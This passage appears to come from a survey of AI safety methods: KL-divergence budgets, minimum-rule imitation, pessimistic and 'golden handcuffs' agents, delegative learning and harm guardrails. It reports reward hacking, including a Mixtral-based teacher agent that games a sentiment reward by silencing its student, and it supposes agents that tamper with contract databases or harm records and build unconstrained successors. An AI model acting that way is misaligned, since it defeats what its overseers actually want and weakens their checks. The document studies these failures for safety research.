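The programs that switch are deceptive hypotheses, and an imitator that acts on the mixture rarely follows them. If Δ were 30 bits, it might follow one about once in a billion lives. An optimiser can choose the same behaviour with certainty, which increases its KL divergence from the base policy only once, by at most 30 bits (about 21 nats). It can also imitate the base policy while it waits for a suitable event, which adds nothing to the divergence.

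More demonstrations help only by including simple events that would otherwise still be to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a million emails, email number 2²⁰ is still to come, and a very short program can recognise it. The largest safe budget therefore hardly rises with more data.

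It is less clear how small a budget would have to be in practice. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, but code for planning and Bayesian updating might well take a thousand bits, or about 693 nats, in an ordinary programming language. An agent that may spend 0.01 nats per word would reach that total after about 69,000 words, so even a generous value of d gives little protection against an agent that writes all day. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend considering the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

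The theorem also doesn't show that the high-scoring policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that near-maximal reward is usually a bad sign. For example, a capable sales agent might score highest by altering the company's contract database. Weak constraints do less damage if the reward is a good measure of what the company wants, or if the agent can't find such strategies.

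Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from one course of action to another uses up the same amount of the limit whichever course receives it, so the agent moves it all to the courses with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-optimal actions become more likely under such a limit, even if the base policy is the demonstrator's own. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could alter the database almost 1 per cent of the time even if the demonstrator never would.

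### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had only learned to predict text. Mixtral was close to the state of the art at the time. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A smaller model, DistilBERT, rated how positive each student reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

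Mixtral also served as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat, but found its size hard to set. When the agent discovered a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this also prevented the agent from learning. They therefore designed a network that can't exceed a total budget for the episode and that sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. They gradually raised the total budget from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

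With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and DistilBERT rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Short turns left room for more turns, and the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in even more. It used most of its budget on the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or reliably silence the student, but it used nearly all of it to push the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

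Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode to 512 tokens without changing the total budget. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the agent didn't behave more like Mixtral. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence.

They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with less optimisation.

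| Comparison | Less optimised policy "better" | Less optimised policy "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The experiment clearly shows that a small budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agent moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly does not reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." But they did not count such conversations, and web text includes broken transcripts with empty lines.

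Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that high-scoring policies have short descriptions. They consider both Mixtral and their training method too weak to exhibit the failure the theorem predicts. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and think it helps explain a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues, who optimised a simple stand-in for a more detailed reward. As the agent moved away from its base policy, the detailed reward first rose and then fell.

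A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested also applying the penalty to high-level summaries, where odd behaviour might stand out more. With the same base policy, the divergence between summaries can't be larger than the divergence between full transcripts, because a summary contains no more evidence about which policy wrote a transcript than the transcript does. The suggestion could help if developers instead learned what normal summaries look like from the demonstrator's conversations.

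### The minimum rule as a base policy

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure the penalty against the minimum rule. While the demonstrator's true policy is in the plausible set, the minimum probability m(a) is never more than π*(a), the probability she gives to the same action herself. For an agent that takes action a with probability π(a), it follows that

π(a) ln(π(a)/m(a)) ≥ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a)).

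Adding this up over all actions and steps gives

KL(agent ‖ minimum rule) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator).

Any agent that stays within its budget under the minimum rule would therefore also stay within it if the developers could measure its divergence from the demonstrator directly. The earlier proof that the demonstrator's policy probably stays in the set still applies, as long as that policy is among the candidates and α is low enough.

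In the discount example, if all three candidates are plausible, the optimiser can no longer make the false promise without incurring an infinite penalty. A Firm representative would sometimes grant a discount, but the optimiser can't do that either, because Reckless never does.

The minimum rule's probabilities usually sum to less than one, so an agent that always acts uses up at least −ln(1 − θ) nats of its budget per step, where θ is the query probability. In the discount example, θ is 0.6, so each email uses at least 0.92 nats or so, and a budget of 20 nats would last about 21 such emails. If the plausible policies have no action in common, no finite budget is enough for the agent to act. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, preferably by asking the demonstrator. They suggest giving zero utility to an interrupted history so that the agent acts whenever its budget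 allows.

They are encouraged by the theorem that queries become rare under the minimum rule. But that theorem assumes that the imitator asks with probability θ, whereas an optimiser with budget left may act instead of asking and so learn less about the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues sum up the change in two slogans. With a penalty for departing from a Bayesian imitator, the agent is meant to avoid anything it knows the demonstrator would never do. A penalty for departing from the minimum rule amounts to "Don't do anything I might never do."

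Even a penalty for diverging from the real demonstrator gives complete protection only against things she would never do, and it only loosely limits things she would rarely do. If one in a million of her correspondences ends in a lawsuit, an agent with a budget of one nat can raise that probability to about 9.5 per cent, and an agent with 14 nats can make a lawsuit certain.

Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the minimum rule for a large model. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of plausible policy. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people, and expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

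### Pessimism about the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a worst case to world models instead of demonstrator policies. These models predict the observations and rewards that follow the agent's actions. The agent ranks them by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of the total. It then picks the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of the models it kept. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the real world they are always above zero.

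Such an agent would rarely explore, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It hands over to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over tends to zero.

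Their safety theorem uses almost the same trick as the theorem about KL penalties, but here it works in the designers' favour. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as an email that cancels every contract at once. Consider a world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No experience can count against this model before E happens, so it keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If it is among the top models, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor. If w is the true model's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

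1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

This holds even if the designers never thought of E, as long as a program can recognise E within the world models' time and memory limits. But β has to be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 2⁻²⁰, keeping the chance of failure to 1 per cent requires models that cover all but about one ten-billionth of the agent's beliefs.

Unlike an imitator with the minimum rule, this agent doesn't ensure that events that would be unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, the long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer will therefore eventually be 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The safety theorem still applies, so a sufficiently pessimistic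 agent will probably leave the flip that makes the observer 99 per cent sure to the mentor. A real disaster could happen in the same way if the agent brings a situation close to disaster and then hands control to the mentor.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an ordinary average that includes one very bad possibility. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could fall as low as −L. Once it expects high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below.

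If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. This reaches −1 when q is 2/(L + 1), so with L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance is enough to trigger the handover. The agent's prior covers all computable worlds, so it always gives some probability to the idea that a new event will ruin everything, and more if a short program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor does if

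L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant. This guarantee has no failure probability and, unlike that of Cohen and Hutter, doesn't depend on how complex the real world is. However, every extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the designers need, and the bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but less and less often. The agent's total shortfall against the best mentor grows more slowly than time, at about T^(2/3). The decline in mentoring can be slow, though. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, then under the theorem's schedule mentors still make about 70 per cent of the choices around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth.

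Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly and that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. They also point out that a mentor who inherits a situation others created may be unable to avoid a disaster, which is the difficulty in the coin example. The agent might also build a successor without these limits, which a mentor would then be unable to stop.

### Relying on a sane advisor

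*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also lets an agent delegate single actions to a person, called the advisor. The method builds on posterior sampling rather than taking a worst case over models. The agent draws one model of the world from its beliefs and plans as if that model were true. Kosoy adds a procedure for deciding when to delegate.

The protection comes from assumptions about the advisor. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorems only need the mentor's policy to be one of the agent's candidates, and a poor mentor just sets a low standard. An earlier version of Kosoy's approach required the advisor to choose the best action more often than any other. The forum post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only, as described earlier, that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take a nearly optimal one. If she takes an action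 in some state, the agent knows that the action isn't catastrophic there and can find out how much reward it yields.

The stronger assumption lets Kosoy bound the agent's regret against the best possible policy, even in a world with irreversible mistakes. But the result is restricted to finitely many states, so it suits a machine with a few settings better than correspondence with clients, where the same history almost never recurs.

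### Worst cases over theories of harm

Bengio and colleagues let any agent choose actions and add a guardrail that can block them. The guardrail uses the same plausibility test as the minimum rule, but applies it to theories that predict how likely an action is to cause harm. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any plausible theory exceeds a limit. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

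Suppose one theory has 95 per cent of the weight and puts the risk of an email at 0.1 per cent, while another has 5 per cent of the weight and puts it at 50 per cent. The weighted average is about 2.6 per cent, so a guardrail that applied a 5 per cent limit to the average would allow the email. The worst-case guardrail blocks it as long as the second theory is plausible.

| Method | Worst case over | What the safety result relies on |
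|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the minimum rule | Policies of the demonstrator | A demonstrator who never does the harmful thing |
| Pessimistic agent | World models | A mentor who never causes the harmful event |
| Golden handcuffs | Nothing, but the average includes a very low reward | Mentors who never cause the harmful event |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Nothing, since the agent plans for one sampled model | An advisor who avoids catastrophes and sometimes acts almost optimally |
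| Harm guardrail | Theories of harm | Data that carry information about harm |

In the game with exploding levers, Bengio and colleagues compared this worst-case guardrail with one that used the average risk. With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed much like the average-risk guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear practical reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail, although it is the only one of the two that comes with a proof.

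The limit on risk applies to single actions, so small risks can add up. If every action carries a 10 per cent risk, an episode of 25 actions ends in an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at that limit.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, so both stay in the plausible set if α is low enough. If tampering itself is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It could also stop the sales agent from altering the contract database, provided the company's data and candidate theories represent such tampering as harmful.
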